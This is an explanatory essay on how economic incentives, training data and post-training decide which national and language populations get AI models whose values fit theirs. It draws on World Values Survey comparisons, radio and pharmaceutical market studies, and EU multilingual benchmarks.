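# Which populations get value-aligned AI first, and the economic incentives that decide it

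## What it means for a population to be served first

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give advice that rests on values and so suits some populations better than others. A model is value-aligned with a population to the degree that its judgements and behaviour match what the population's members value. A population may be a nation, a language community or a religious group. Developers do not serve every population at once, and economic incentives are one explanation of whom they serve first. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat et al., 2025) traces the uneven coverage of current systems through data, models, tests and staff, and also links it to money, because companies see less profit in applications for small or poor groups. (WEIRD is psychologists' shorthand for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Lasting differences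 in how well AI fits different populations' values amount to value inequality.

A user might ask a chatbot whether to turn down a good job abroad to look after their ageing parents. In a country where most people regard such care as a duty that comes before a career, a well-fitted reply would start from that duty, with questions such as whether a sibling lives nearby, whether the parents could move too, or whether the employer would hold the job for a year. Advice to set boundaries, not feel guilty and consider a care home would fit badly there, even if it were fluent, kind and factually correct. The same advice may be just what people want in a country where most people regard such care as the grown child's choice. A reply based on duty would be the poor one there, because it would presume an obligation that the user never accepted.

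Neither country is unanimous. Researchers often use a group's majority answer to represent the whole group. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this, and acknowledges that it hides disagreement among the group's members. A model that gave every user the majority's answer would fit the population on average but fail the people who disagree with that answer.

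### Access, language, knowledge and values

An AI system can serve a population well or badly in four ways, which public discussion tends to conflate. Access is whether people can use a system at a price they can afford. Language performance is how well the model works in their language. Cultural knowledge is how much correct information it has about their history, customs and institutions. Value alignment is how well its judgement fits their values. A user in the country of duty might have a cheap subscription and get a grammatical reply that correctly describes the local pension system, but still receive advice that her whole family would find cold.

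*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes questions that call for knowledge, such as "What is the current immigration rate?", from questions that call for a value judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The paper measures a model's values on a topic by asking it many questions of the second kind and averaging how often its replies are supportive, opposed or neutral.

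Tests show that a model's language ability and its cultural knowledge do not always match. *MSQA* (2026) compared 21 leading models on 1,064 questions sourced natively in 11 language groups, and reports that strong multilingual performance can hide weak knowledge of the cultures concerned. Models can also have knowledge of a country but perform poorly in its language. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models often had more factual knowledge of China, India and Japan than of Germany or Spain, even though they performed poorly in Chinese and Hindi. The models it tested, including GPT-4, are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current performance, but the mismatch is still informative. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), a review, also concludes that researchers should test language coverage and cultural competence separately.

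A single model's value alignment can vary by language. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a scoring model rated replies to 1,623 prompts from 1 to 5 on how appropriate they were for Arab culture. Google's Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.92 on the Arabic prompts, 3.26 on English translations and 3.07 on Chinese translations. Allam-7B, a much smaller model specialised in Arabic, averaged 3.47, 2.97 and 2.50 in the same order. Machine translation may account for some of the drop, although a human audit supported the method. An Arab professional who uses such a model in English at work therefore gets less culturally appropriate replies than when using it in Arabic at home.

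Mihalcea and colleagues give an imagined case that could be seen as a failure of either knowledge or values. An eleven-year-old Romanian boy asks for male role models, and the system suggests Nicolae Ceaușescu, the former dictator, because of his significant role in Romanian history. They classify this as missing cultural knowledge. But Ceaușescu did play a significant role, and the system's mistake is to treat an important person as one worth imitating. More facts about Romania would help only if the system also learned how Romanians judge them.

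### Where values enter a model, and who pays

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the usual stages of building a model. In pretraining, developers train a network on a very large body of text. This produces a base model that can continue a text but is not yet much use for particular tasks. In post-training, they train the model on selected examples that teach it to follow instructions and behave in certain ways.

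Pretraining data come largely from the web, so the people who write most online supply many of the opinions and facts in them. Mihalcea and colleagues estimate that 37% of the world's population has little or no internet access, and web scraping misses these people. Developers pay for collecting the text and for computing, but authors, publishers and public institutions bore the cost of writing it long before. A population with few books and websites in its language cannot catch up in a year or two.

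Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that this step largely sets a model's values, and does so quickly. When they trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, and nearly all of the change came in the first 9% of training. When they instead trained the same Llama model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, it became more supportive of immigration. Such data cost little because another model has already written the answers, and the new model picks up that older model's value judgements along with its skills.

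Preference data comes next. It records which of several answers people judged better. The developer, or a government or charity in its place, pays annotators to make these judgments, so the data reflects the judgments of whoever is hired. Mihalcea and colleagues cite a 2018 study of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, in which 75% of workers came from the United States and 16% from India. A few projects have since recruited annotators from dozens of countries, but recruiting more representative annotators may not be enough. In the ordinary preference data that Bhatia and colleagues examined, the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values, so training on them barely changed the model's values. The model's values did shift when the researchers trained it on pairs built to differ in values. A population that pays for preference data therefore gets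 little value alignment for its money unless the answers being compared differ on something it cares about.

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when two groups contribute unequal amounts of training data. They took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagreed, dividing people by party, education or religion, and built training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples. On questions that the training covered, the models' answers were more one-sided than the data. When a group supplied 70% of the examples, its view accounted for more than 70% of the answers that matched either side. Letting the models reason before they answered brought the results close to the data's proportions, though the larger group still had an advantage. The experiment used small models and American groups, so extending its results to nations and to the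 most capable models is an inference.

The same experiment suggests that adapting a model after others have shaped it may cost more, depending on the method. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced examples removed an existing leaning, but training on preference pairs left much of it in place, and only a clear majority of opposing examples could undo the strongest leanings.

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and on 29 October 2026 it announced a version organised around five values, including care and faithfulness to human intent, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the rules and sets the boundaries, companies that build on its models direct their own applications within them,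 and users direct the work. The revision adds a default of following relevant social norms, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the fixed prohibitions and the order of authority essentially unchanged. In its equivalent document for its model Claude, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic hopes that people across ethical traditions would find the model's conduct sensible and "culturally savvy". The developer bears the cost of writing such rules, and because one text covers every country, the cost per population is low and the rules are general.

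Localisation, the work of fitting a global model or product to one country's language, law and norms, is an additional cost. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) promises systems that reflect local "cultural norms and values" and mentions a pilot for students in Estonia. It allows localisation to change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts. An earlier version of the rules, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), allowed localisation to override only the weakest level of principle, except where local law required more. Advice about ageing parents depends on few disputed facts, so these limits seem to leave some room for a local answer, though how much is unclear. The developer, a local company or a government may pay for localisation, depending on the contract.

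Finally, a user, or a company running an application, can prompt the model to answer as a person from a named society would, a technique called cultural prompting. This adds a few words of text each time, and someone has to write and test them. The gains look modest. In the Arabic test, an instruction about culture raised the score of Fanar 2.0, an Arabic-centred model, from 3.86 to 3.99, while switching from Arabic to English lowered it by 0.52 points. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that asking a model to adopt a culture's perspective often produces superficial stereotypes. A model's default values are those it expresses when no prompt specifies whose values to adopt, and prompting puts the burden on the people those defaults fit worst. Researchers use international surveys to find out whose values the defaults resemble.

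### The investment rule

Most of these expenses are fixed. A set of annotated examples or a legal review costs about the same whether a hundred thousand people benefit or a hundred million. Together they make up the adaptation cost: the fixed cost of fitting a model to one population, including data, annotators, tests, legal work and staff. A profit-seeking developer will pay it when

users × yearly margin per user × share of that margin gained by adapting + outside funding ≥ adaptation cost.

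The margin is a user's payments, or the advertising income she brings, minus the cost of running the model for her. The gain from adapting comes from new customers, retained customers and higher prices. Outside funding is money from a government, charity or other sponsor.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose adapting raises the margin by 2% and costs $3 million, and nobody offers outside funding.

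| Population | Users | Yearly margin per user | Yearly gain from adapting | Missing from $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | $40 | $8 million | nothing |
| B | 100 million | $1 | $2 million | $1 million |
| C | 300,000 | $40 | $240,000 | $2.76 million |

The developer serves only A. B has ten times as many people as A, but each brings in too little. C's people each bring in as much as A's, but there are too few of them. A sponsor could get the developer to serve B by paying one cent per user, but would have to pay $9.20 per user for C. Serving B would pay for itself if the gain from adapting were 3% instead of 2%, while serving C would require a gain of 25%.

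Populations qualify in order as adaptations last longer or costs fall. The rule compares one year's gain with the whole cost, which suits a developer that must redo the work for each yearly model. If an adaptation stayed useful for two years, B would qualify without help, but C would need an adaptation that lasted twelve and a half. If better tools halved the cost each year, B would qualify after one year and C after four. In this sense, a population is served first if the product of its users, margin and gain is large, or if a sponsor is willing to cover the difference.

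The gain from adapting is probably the hardest quantity in the rule to estimate. It depends on competition. A developer loses little by ignoring a population when every available model fits it equally badly, because users have no better option. The developer loses more if a rival's model fits them well. Developers also act on what they expect to earn, and Mihalcea and colleagues suspect that developers underrate small communities. In B's case, an error of one percentage point would be enough to change the decision.

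Developers face the same financial incentives wherever they come from. Mihalcea and colleagues imagine Maria, who runs a small technology company in Romania and wants to build an AI assistant for daily chores. She can target the United States and Western Europe, where customers have money, or Romania and its neighbours, where values are closer to her own vision but returns are less certain. They write that funding from governments and philanthropists could influence such choices, but that neither source is dependable, because some governments lack the means and charities must weigh AI against other needs.

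### Evidence from radio stations and new drugs

The same reasoning appears in *Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 1999), which argues that markets can fail to protect minority tastes when products have fixed costs. Economists had held that markets protect these tastes better than voting does, because each buyer gets what she pays for. But a restaurant needs a minimum number of customers, so someone in Fargo, North Dakota, who wants Afghan food will find it only if enough other people there want it too. A larger market helps a consumer only to the extent that others in it share her tastes.

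He tested the idea on 246 American radio markets in 1997. A station costs the same to run no matter how many people listen, and Black and white listeners preferred very different programmes. Markets with larger Black populations had more stations aimed at Black listeners, and a larger share of their Black residents listened to the radio. A larger white population did not benefit Black listeners and may have harmed them. The pattern was similar between Hispanic and non-Hispanic listeners and between age groups.

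Waldfogel illustrates the possible harm with a fruit market in which a seller needs ten customers to survive. Five people eat only apples, and five others prefer bananas but accept apples, so an apple seller can stay in business. Then five people arrive who eat only bananas. A banana seller opens, the flexible five switch to it, and the apple seller closes, so the town's growth has left the apple lovers worse off. Bilingual AI users could have the same effect. If they prefer a strong English-language model once one appears, a service in their first language may lose the customers it needs, which would hurt neighbours who speak only that language. Waldfogel's remedy in the example is a lower fixed cost. If a seller needs only one customer to survive, both fruits stay on sale.

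Thin service for a minority may not be a misuse of resources. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2016), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, stress that less variety does not by itself show that a market is biased. They then estimated how much weight a planner would have to give each group's welfare to choose the radio stations that actually existed, and found weights two to three times as high for white listeners as for Black listeners. The distinction between thin service and misused resources also separates B from C in the invented populations. The $3 million comes to 30 cents per person in A, $10 in C and 3 cents in B. B costs the least per person to serve, but the developer passes it over because its people have little to spend.

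Medicines offer a test of how strongly invention follows money. Such tests are difficult because good products also create large markets. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American baby-boom generation, which shrank the market for drugs that young people take and enlarged the market for those that middle-aged people take, regardless of which drugs were discovered. A 1% larger potential market led to 4% more new non-generic drugs, and between 4% and 6% more drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States. But a 1% rise in the potential market also went with a rise of about 4% in actual sales, so innovation grew roughly in proportion to sales.

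Their theoretical model has a cut-off much like the one in the investment rule. The rate at which new drugs appear for a group of patients is

n = max(δ(λ − 1)γY − r, 0),

where δ is the productivity of research, λ the factor by which each new drug improves on the last, γ the share of income that patients spend on the drug, Y the group's total income and r the interest rate. Headcount and wealth enter together through Y, as users and margin do above. If Y is small enough, the rate is zero and firms do no research for that group at all. Acemoglu and Linn mention malaria, where earlier work blamed weak research on patients' limited ability to pay. They also cite a study that found a relative decline in deaths from rare diseases after the United States began to subsidise drugs for them, which is outside funding at work.

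The size of the effect is in dispute. Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues later estimated in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* that a market 10% larger brings about 2.5% more new drugs. If that rate held over a wide range, a market ten times as large would attract fewer than twice as many new drugs. Both estimates support the direction of the investment rule, but the lower one suggests that money explains less of the difference between populations than a proportional rule would imply.

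### One model for everyone

Unlike radio or medicine, a single AI model serves everyone at once. If no firm develops a drug for a rare disease, its patients have no drug. The members of B and C can still use the model built with A in mind, and they benefit when its mathematics or medical knowledge improves, but it doesn't fit them as well. This is a milder deprivation than having no drug, but it is easier to miss. Patients know when no treatment exists, whereas *MSQA* found that models were confident even in cultural areas where their knowledge was weak, so users get no warning.

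An adaptation made for one population can also benefit others. Test questions or annotated examples made for one Arabic-speaking country may serve several, and an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, lets a second developer build on the first one's work. These spillovers lower the adaptation cost for later developers, but they also weaken the first developer's motive to pay, since competitors and their customers get part of the benefit. This is a reason to expect private firms to adapt less than would be worthwhile for all populations together, and it strengthens the case for outside funding.

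Some spillovers are unwelcome. Liu and colleagues trained small models on the outputs of larger ones that had acquired a leaning towards one group. The small models acquired the same leaning, even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. A cheap local model made this way could carry a foreign developer's values into a product with a local name. Multilingual models involve a related trade-off. Developers try to make a model represent different languages in similar ways, so that what it learns in English is available in Swahili. This is useful for chemistry questions, but *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) warns that the same methods can erase answers that ought to differ from place to place.

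Distance matters less for AI than it did for radio. Waldfogel expected satellite and internet services to help people whose tastes differ from their neighbours', because scattered listeners could together form an audience. A model can pool the speakers of a language across every country where they live, which raises the number of users in the rule. Unlike a station broadcasting one programme, it can also give different people different answers, so serving B need not take anything away from A. But the developer needs data on what people in B value and a way to tell when a user belongs to B. In the Arabic test, much of that second kind of information came from the language of the prompt, which is why the Arab professional who writes in English gets the less fitting reply.

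## Which countries' values current models express

By default, the models available in 2026 tend to answer questions about values more like people in Western countries than like people elsewhere. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), Nguyen and Ahmad put ten survey questions to twelve models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four small Chinese models. Two models refused some of the questions, and the other ten all leaned towards values such as tolerance of diversity, on which English-speaking and northern European countries score highly. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues found in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) that mentioning the user's country does little to change this.

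### How the standard test works

Most of this research relies on the World Values Survey, an academic project that has interviewed representative samples of adults around the world since 1981 on subjects from religion to corruption. Its latest completed round ran from 2017 to 2022. Researchers ask a model a survey question and have it choose one of the listed answers. They compare its choice with the share of people in each country who chose each answer, calculate the distance between the two, and average it over many questions.

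Suppose a model is asked whether grown children have a duty to look after their ageing parents, and its output is "disagree". The percentages here are invented.

| Reply | Steps from the model's reply | Country of duty | Country of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 2 | 50% | 5% |
| Agree | 1 | 30% | 15% |
| Disagree | 0 | 15% | 30% |
| Strongly disagree | 1 | 5% | 50% |

In the country of duty, people are on average 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.35 steps from the model. Two replies can be at most three steps apart, so dividing by three gives a distance of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the country of choice, the average is 0.75 steps, a distance of 0.25. The model is therefore closer to the country of choice. No other single reply would have brought it closer, because people there disagree with one another, and the distance can be zero only if everyone in a country gives the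 same reply.

Wedgwood and colleagues use this measure for questions with ordered replies. Many other studies turn the answers to ten questions into a point on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which charts countries by their values. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and gender equality. Its vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. These studies measure how far a model is from a country by the straight-line distance between their points.

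A prompt that names no country tests the model's default values, while one that asks for the answer an Egyptian would give mainly tests the model's knowledge of Egyptian culture.

### What models know and what they apply

Wedgwood and colleagues compared these kinds of prompt by asking four models 101 questions from the survey in seven languages, covering 13 countries. The table shows each model's average distance from people's answers when the question was in English and named no country, and how much each change of prompt reduced that distance. A negative number means the model moved further away.

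| Model | Starting distance | Local language only | User says "I am from..." | Model answers as if from the country | Model predicts how someone from there would answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

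Asking in the local language barely helped, and it moved three of the four models' answers further from those of the people who speak it. Asking for a prediction of local people's answers helped most, except with Claude. It cut GPT-5.4's distance from those answers by about a fifth, compared with about 2% when the user said where she was from. GPT-5.4 evidently has much more information about what Jordanians think than it uses when a Jordanian asks. That doesn't settle whether it should use more, because the user may disagree with most of her compatriots. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on that question.

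The predictions improved most for countries whose values are far from the models' defaults, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. They improved little for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's got worse for all three. Religion was the easiest subject to predict, and trust in institutions was among the hardest. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust from Indians than they report, and failed to predict the high trust that Chinese respondents report. The models seem to have learned the broad contrast between devout and secular societies, but not how people regard their own courts or police, which matters when someone asks whether to take a dispute to the police or to a respected relative.

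Models built for one language did no better than the general models. When Jais-2-8B, an Arabic model, predicted how people in the three Arab countries would answer, its answers moved 0.022 further from theirs, while those of the four general models moved between 0.036 and 0.121 closer. Airavata, a Hindi model, matched Claude on India but trailed the other three. Jais has 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 has 235 billion, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of local training from that of size, but it suggests that a small local model is not a reliable way to get a better cultural fit.

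### The earlier tests

Models have leaned towards Western values since the first popular chatbots. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues) compared an OpenAI model's answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. A later review, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), identifies the model as GPT-3.5. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across 49 countries, the resemblance fell as cultural distance from the United States grew, with a correlation of −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

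The lean extended beyond opinions to how the model grouped things. Atari and colleagues also gave it sets of three, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and asked which two belong together. People in Western countries more often pair hair with beard, because they belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. The model's pairings most resembled those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

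In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) placed five OpenAI models on the Inglehart–Welzel map of cultural values with 107 countries and territories. By default, GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. They then used cultural prompting, telling each model to respond as an average person born and living in a given country. This reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the countries' own positions from 2.42 to 1.57. Prompting moved GPT-4o closer to 71% of the countries, GPT-4 closer to 78% and GPT-4-turbo closer to 81%.

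For the remaining 19% to 29%, the instruction either didn't help or made the match worse. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan shrank from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland grew from 0.20 to 2.43, so it resembled Finns much more without the instruction to answer as one. The newer models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested also gained most in countries far from their defaults and least in Western ones. Both results would make sense if naming a country led a model to exaggerate what sets that country apart, though neither paper tests this.

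Two studies from late 2025 found prompting less effective. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten American, European and Chinese models on 63 questions in 11 languages. For each question, it measured how closely the variation in models' answers between countries matched the variation in people's answers. On the World Values Survey questions, the average correlation was 0.23 when only the language changed and 0.38 when the prompt also named a culture. It was highest, at 0.44, when the prompt named the culture in English, so naming it in people's own language was less effective.

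The models stayed near their defaults even when asked to answer as someone from a particular country. When the prompt asked in English for an Indian person's answers, the replies across 23 questions correlated at 0.20 with those of Indians and at 0.72 with those of Americans. With the Egyptian version, the replies matched those of Egyptians (0.48) better, but they matched those of Americans (0.47) about equally well. All ten models showed similar patterns, wherever their developers were based. They fitted Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States much better than the other seven countries. Some of the adaptation relied on stereotypes. For example, Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, described an ideal job leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields.

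Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, used a different questionnaire, developed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, to compare six models with the United States and China. OpenAI's GPT-5 and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek resembled the United States, and neither Chinese prompts nor instructions to answer as a Chinese person brought them close to China. The older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did adapt, so newer models were not always easier to steer. The exact distances should be treated with caution because Hofstede's scores include constants that he did not publish for the human data. *LLMs and Cultural Values* argues that this rules out comparing absolute scores, which Luther and Brown did using constants they chose themselves.

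### Whether better language skills bring better fit

If a model's values moved closer to those of a language's speakers as it got better at the language, companies seeking more customers would improve value alignment as a by-product. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested for this link in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. The researchers asked a model to imagine surveying several random people on a topic and to write down their responses, rather than to give its own opinion. Another model sorted the responses into those for and against, and the researchers compared the proportions with real surveys.

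In one study, models in Google's Gemma family that had better skills in a language also matched its speakers' values more closely. In OpenAI's family, this relationship was absent or negative in every language tested except English. A model's consistency from one run to the next predicted the match better than its language skills did. A company can therefore improve its product's Danish without bringing the product's values closer to those of Danish speakers. The study shows that better language skills don't always bring a closer match, but it covered only three European languages besides English and models that are now old, so it doesn't show how the two are related today in Hindi or Swahili.

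Models also do not seem to express a fixed set of values in each language. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the language of a prompt shifts the position a model treats as politically neutral, but that the gap between two languages on one topic can shrink or reverse on another.

### Problems with the method

A survey question requires a model to pick one answer, though in a conversation it might present several views. Some models refuse. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models that Nguyen and Ahmad could not place on the map, declined every version of the questions on homosexuality and abortion, which are among those that divide countries most. Refusals can also inflate a model's score. Gemini's prediction score, the best in the table above, covers only the 79% of questions for which it gave a usable answer, against 97% for GPT-5.4, and Gemini refused most often in Arabic. Models also may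 not answer as a person would. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure as very important and sometimes as not important at all, giving the reason that an AI doesn't need any.

Answers also change with small changes in wording. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first one in 25 of 29 rewordings. Nguyen and Ahmad compared such noise with the differences between models, using the ratio

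(variation between repeated runs + variation between rewordings) ÷ variation between models.

A ratio above 1 means that noise exceeds the differences the test is meant to detect, which was the case for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question (42%). Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model, Mistral-7B, by up to 2.4 units on the map. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o were the same distance apart in that study, so it gives little basis for calling one more Western than the other. There is stronger evidence that the models share a Western lean, because the ratio compares noise with the spread between models, not between countries. If all models gave nearly the same Western answer, the ratio would be high even though they clearly differed from Jordanians. But Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, so their results don't show how the Chinese and Arabic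 models would answer in their main languages.

The human survey data used in the comparison has faults too. Translation can change a question. In the English survey, people judge whether children suffer when a mother works for pay, while in the Vietnamese one they judge whether children suffer when she spends too much time working. Interviewers in Egypt did not ask about homosexuality or sex before marriage. National averages also hide disagreement. If half a country rates something 1 out of 10 and the other half rates it 9, a model that answers 5 matches the average but not the view of anyone in the country. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) addresses this by grouping ten countries by how ethnically mixed they are and examining how far people in each share one set of answers. Ethnic mix is only a rough guide, since people of the same ethnicity can also disagree by age, class or faith.

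The most serious doubt is whether multiple-choice answers predict the advice a model gives. People's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with their behaviour, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of models. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, which scored full replies for how well they suited Arab culture, found that the language of the prompt made more difference than an instruction about culture. The survey studies found the opposite, though they used different questions, models and scores, so the conflict may have several causes. Even so, it makes survey results a weak basis for predicting the advice a chatbot would give someone about her ageing parents.

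### What text volume says about economic causes

The best-known attempt to explain the differences between countries tested models that are now outdated. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo 94 questions from the survey for 21 pairs of country and language, telling the model to answer as a citizen of the country. They counted an answer as an error if it missed the national average by at least half of that average, such as an answer of 4 where people averaged 8 out of 10. This rule is stricter where averages are low, since a two-point miss is an error if the average is 4 but not if it is 8.

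The logarithm of the number of websites in a language, used as a measure of its digital resources, accounted for 44% of the variance in GPT-4o's accuracy and 72% in GPT-4-turbo's. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times higher for the languages with the fewest resources than for those with the most. Because the prompts named the country, these figures measure how well the models could imitate a population, not whose values they express by default.

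The amount of text in a language depends on much more than its number of speakers. According to the figures Kazemi and colleagues use, German has 95 million native speakers and 5.4% of the world's websites, while Hindi has 350 million and 0.04%. German therefore has about 500 times as many websites per speaker. The correlation is thus good evidence that large populations can be badly represented, and website counts offer a reasonable first guess at which ones.

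The finding from Kazemi and colleagues is much weaker evidence about causes, as they acknowledge. They did not control for income per head or for cultural similarity to rich countries. Atari and colleagues found that GPT's resemblance to a country's people correlated at 0.85 with the logarithm of income per head and at 0.69 with internet use. Rich countries tend to have more internet users, more text and values closer to American ones, and 21 data points are too few to separate these influences. Controlling for the amount of text would also hide part of the effect of wealth, because wealth helps to produce text.

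Text volume is also a separate explanation from the incentive in the investment rule. A developer that scrapes the whole web will learn more about Germans than about Hindi speakers even if it never considers what either group might pay. Both explanations predict that rich populations come first, but the remedies differ, because a subsidy can change a developer's decision much faster than it can fill a gap in text.

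The change between the two OpenAI models hints that a developer's choices matter. From GPT-4-turbo to GPT-4o, the error rate for low-resource languages fell by ten percentage points relative to the rate for high-resource languages, partly because results for high-resource languages, particularly American English, got worse. GPT-4o splits Hindi text into far fewer units than earlier models did, and Kazemi and colleagues suspect that its training data and methods also changed. OpenAI has not published enough about the training to show what caused the improvement or the decline.

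Other results count against a simple link between developers' effort and how well a model fits a country's values. *LLMs and Cultural Values* notes that Meta officially tuned its Llama model for Hindi and Portuguese but not for Dutch or Japanese, yet the model fitted the Netherlands and Japan better than India and Brazil. DeepSeek's models fit the United States better than China, their home market. Spending on a language may improve a model's fluency without changing its values much, as one would expect from Rystrøm and colleagues' results. Better evidence on economic causes would come from populations that are rich but produce little text, or from testing how well models fit the same population before and after someone paid for work on values.

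## How the European Union's 24 official languages are served

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles everyone to write to the Union's institutions in any of its 24 official languages and to get an answer in the same language. German has about 96 million speakers in the countries where it is official and Maltese has about half a million, but the two have equal legal standing. The duty to reply in the same language binds public institutions but not the companies that sell AI, so the Union is a good place to test whether markets serve these languages equally.

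Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, counted the research papers on each language and found that the approximate GDP of a language's users predicted the count with substantially less error than the number of users did, although the two tend to rise together. Papers that covered more languages did not attract more citations, so researchers had little professional reason to look beyond English. The count excludes products that companies developed privately.

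Blasi and colleagues also proposed a measure of how well a technology meets demand across languages:

M = Σ d(ℓ) × u(ℓ), where d(ℓ) = n(ℓ)^τ ÷ Σ n^τ.

Here u(ℓ) is how well the technology works in language ℓ, as a fraction of the best possible result, and n(ℓ) is the number of speakers. Setting τ to 1 counts every speaker equally, while setting it to 0 counts every language equally. Suppose German and Maltese are the only languages, and a system works perfectly in German and half as well in Maltese. With τ at 1, M is 0.997, because German has 190 times as many speakers. With τ at 0, M is 0.75. A company that counts customers would see almost nothing to fix, but a legislator who takes the languages' equal standing literally would see a serious failure.

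### A test made of games

*Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest recent evidence. It tests nine models on 14 dialogue games in 30 languages: the EU's 24 official languages plus Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian. In one game, a model describes a word without using certain related words, and a second copy of the model guesses it. In others, two copies negotiate how to divide items, or one tells the other how to redraw a picture on a grid. A program gives the instructions, checks each reply against the rules and decides whether the players reached the goal, so nobody has to write reference answers in each language. Each model played 400 rounds per language (380 in Chinese, which has no five-letter words for Wordle), about 108,000 rounds in all.

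The score for a language combines reliability with skill:

score = percentage of rounds completed × average quality of the completed rounds ÷ 100.

Google's Gemma-4, for example, completed 52.5% of its Irish rounds without breaking the rules, with a quality of 32.1 out of 100 in those rounds, which gives it a score of 16.9. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 92.9% with a quality of 91.3, for a score of about 85.

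To compare these scores with money, Hakimov and colleagues defined the linguistic economic footprint, the share of national output attributable to a language's speakers, summed over the countries where the language is official or co-official:

footprint(ℓ) = Σ GDP(c) × speakers of ℓ in c ÷ population of c.

Maltese is official only in Malta, where GDP is $25 billion and 88.4% of people speak the language, so its economic footprint is 25 × 0.884 = $22.1 billion. Only 21.7% of people in Ireland speak Irish, but its footprint is $132 billion because Ireland's economy is much larger. That is more than Bulgarian's $101 billion, even though Bulgarian has about five times as many speakers.

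| Language | Footprint ($ billion) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | Average of the seven open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 34,425 | 91.8 | 84.4 | 65.6 | 54.4 |
| German | 5,693 | 90.7 | 85.5 | 67.3 | 52.3 |
| Polish | 918 | 89.5 | 82.3 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Romanian | 323 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 61.9 | 44.1 |
| Irish | 132 | 84.9 | 76.3 | 40.5 | 26.3 |
| Bulgarian | 101 | 92.4 | 80.6 | 68.9 | 50.7 |
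| Latvian | 42 | 91.8 | 79.9 | 61.9 | 44.7 |
| Estonian | 28 | 92.3 | 81.8 | 65.5 | 41.6 |
| Maltese | 22 | 92.0 | 75.6 | 45.4 | 33.0 |

GLM-5.2, from China, was the best of the open-weight models. Both commercial models beat every open-weight model in all 24 official languages. The weaker commercial model's lead over the best open-weight model ranged from 5.6 points in Greek to 35.8 in Irish.

### Where money and text predict performance

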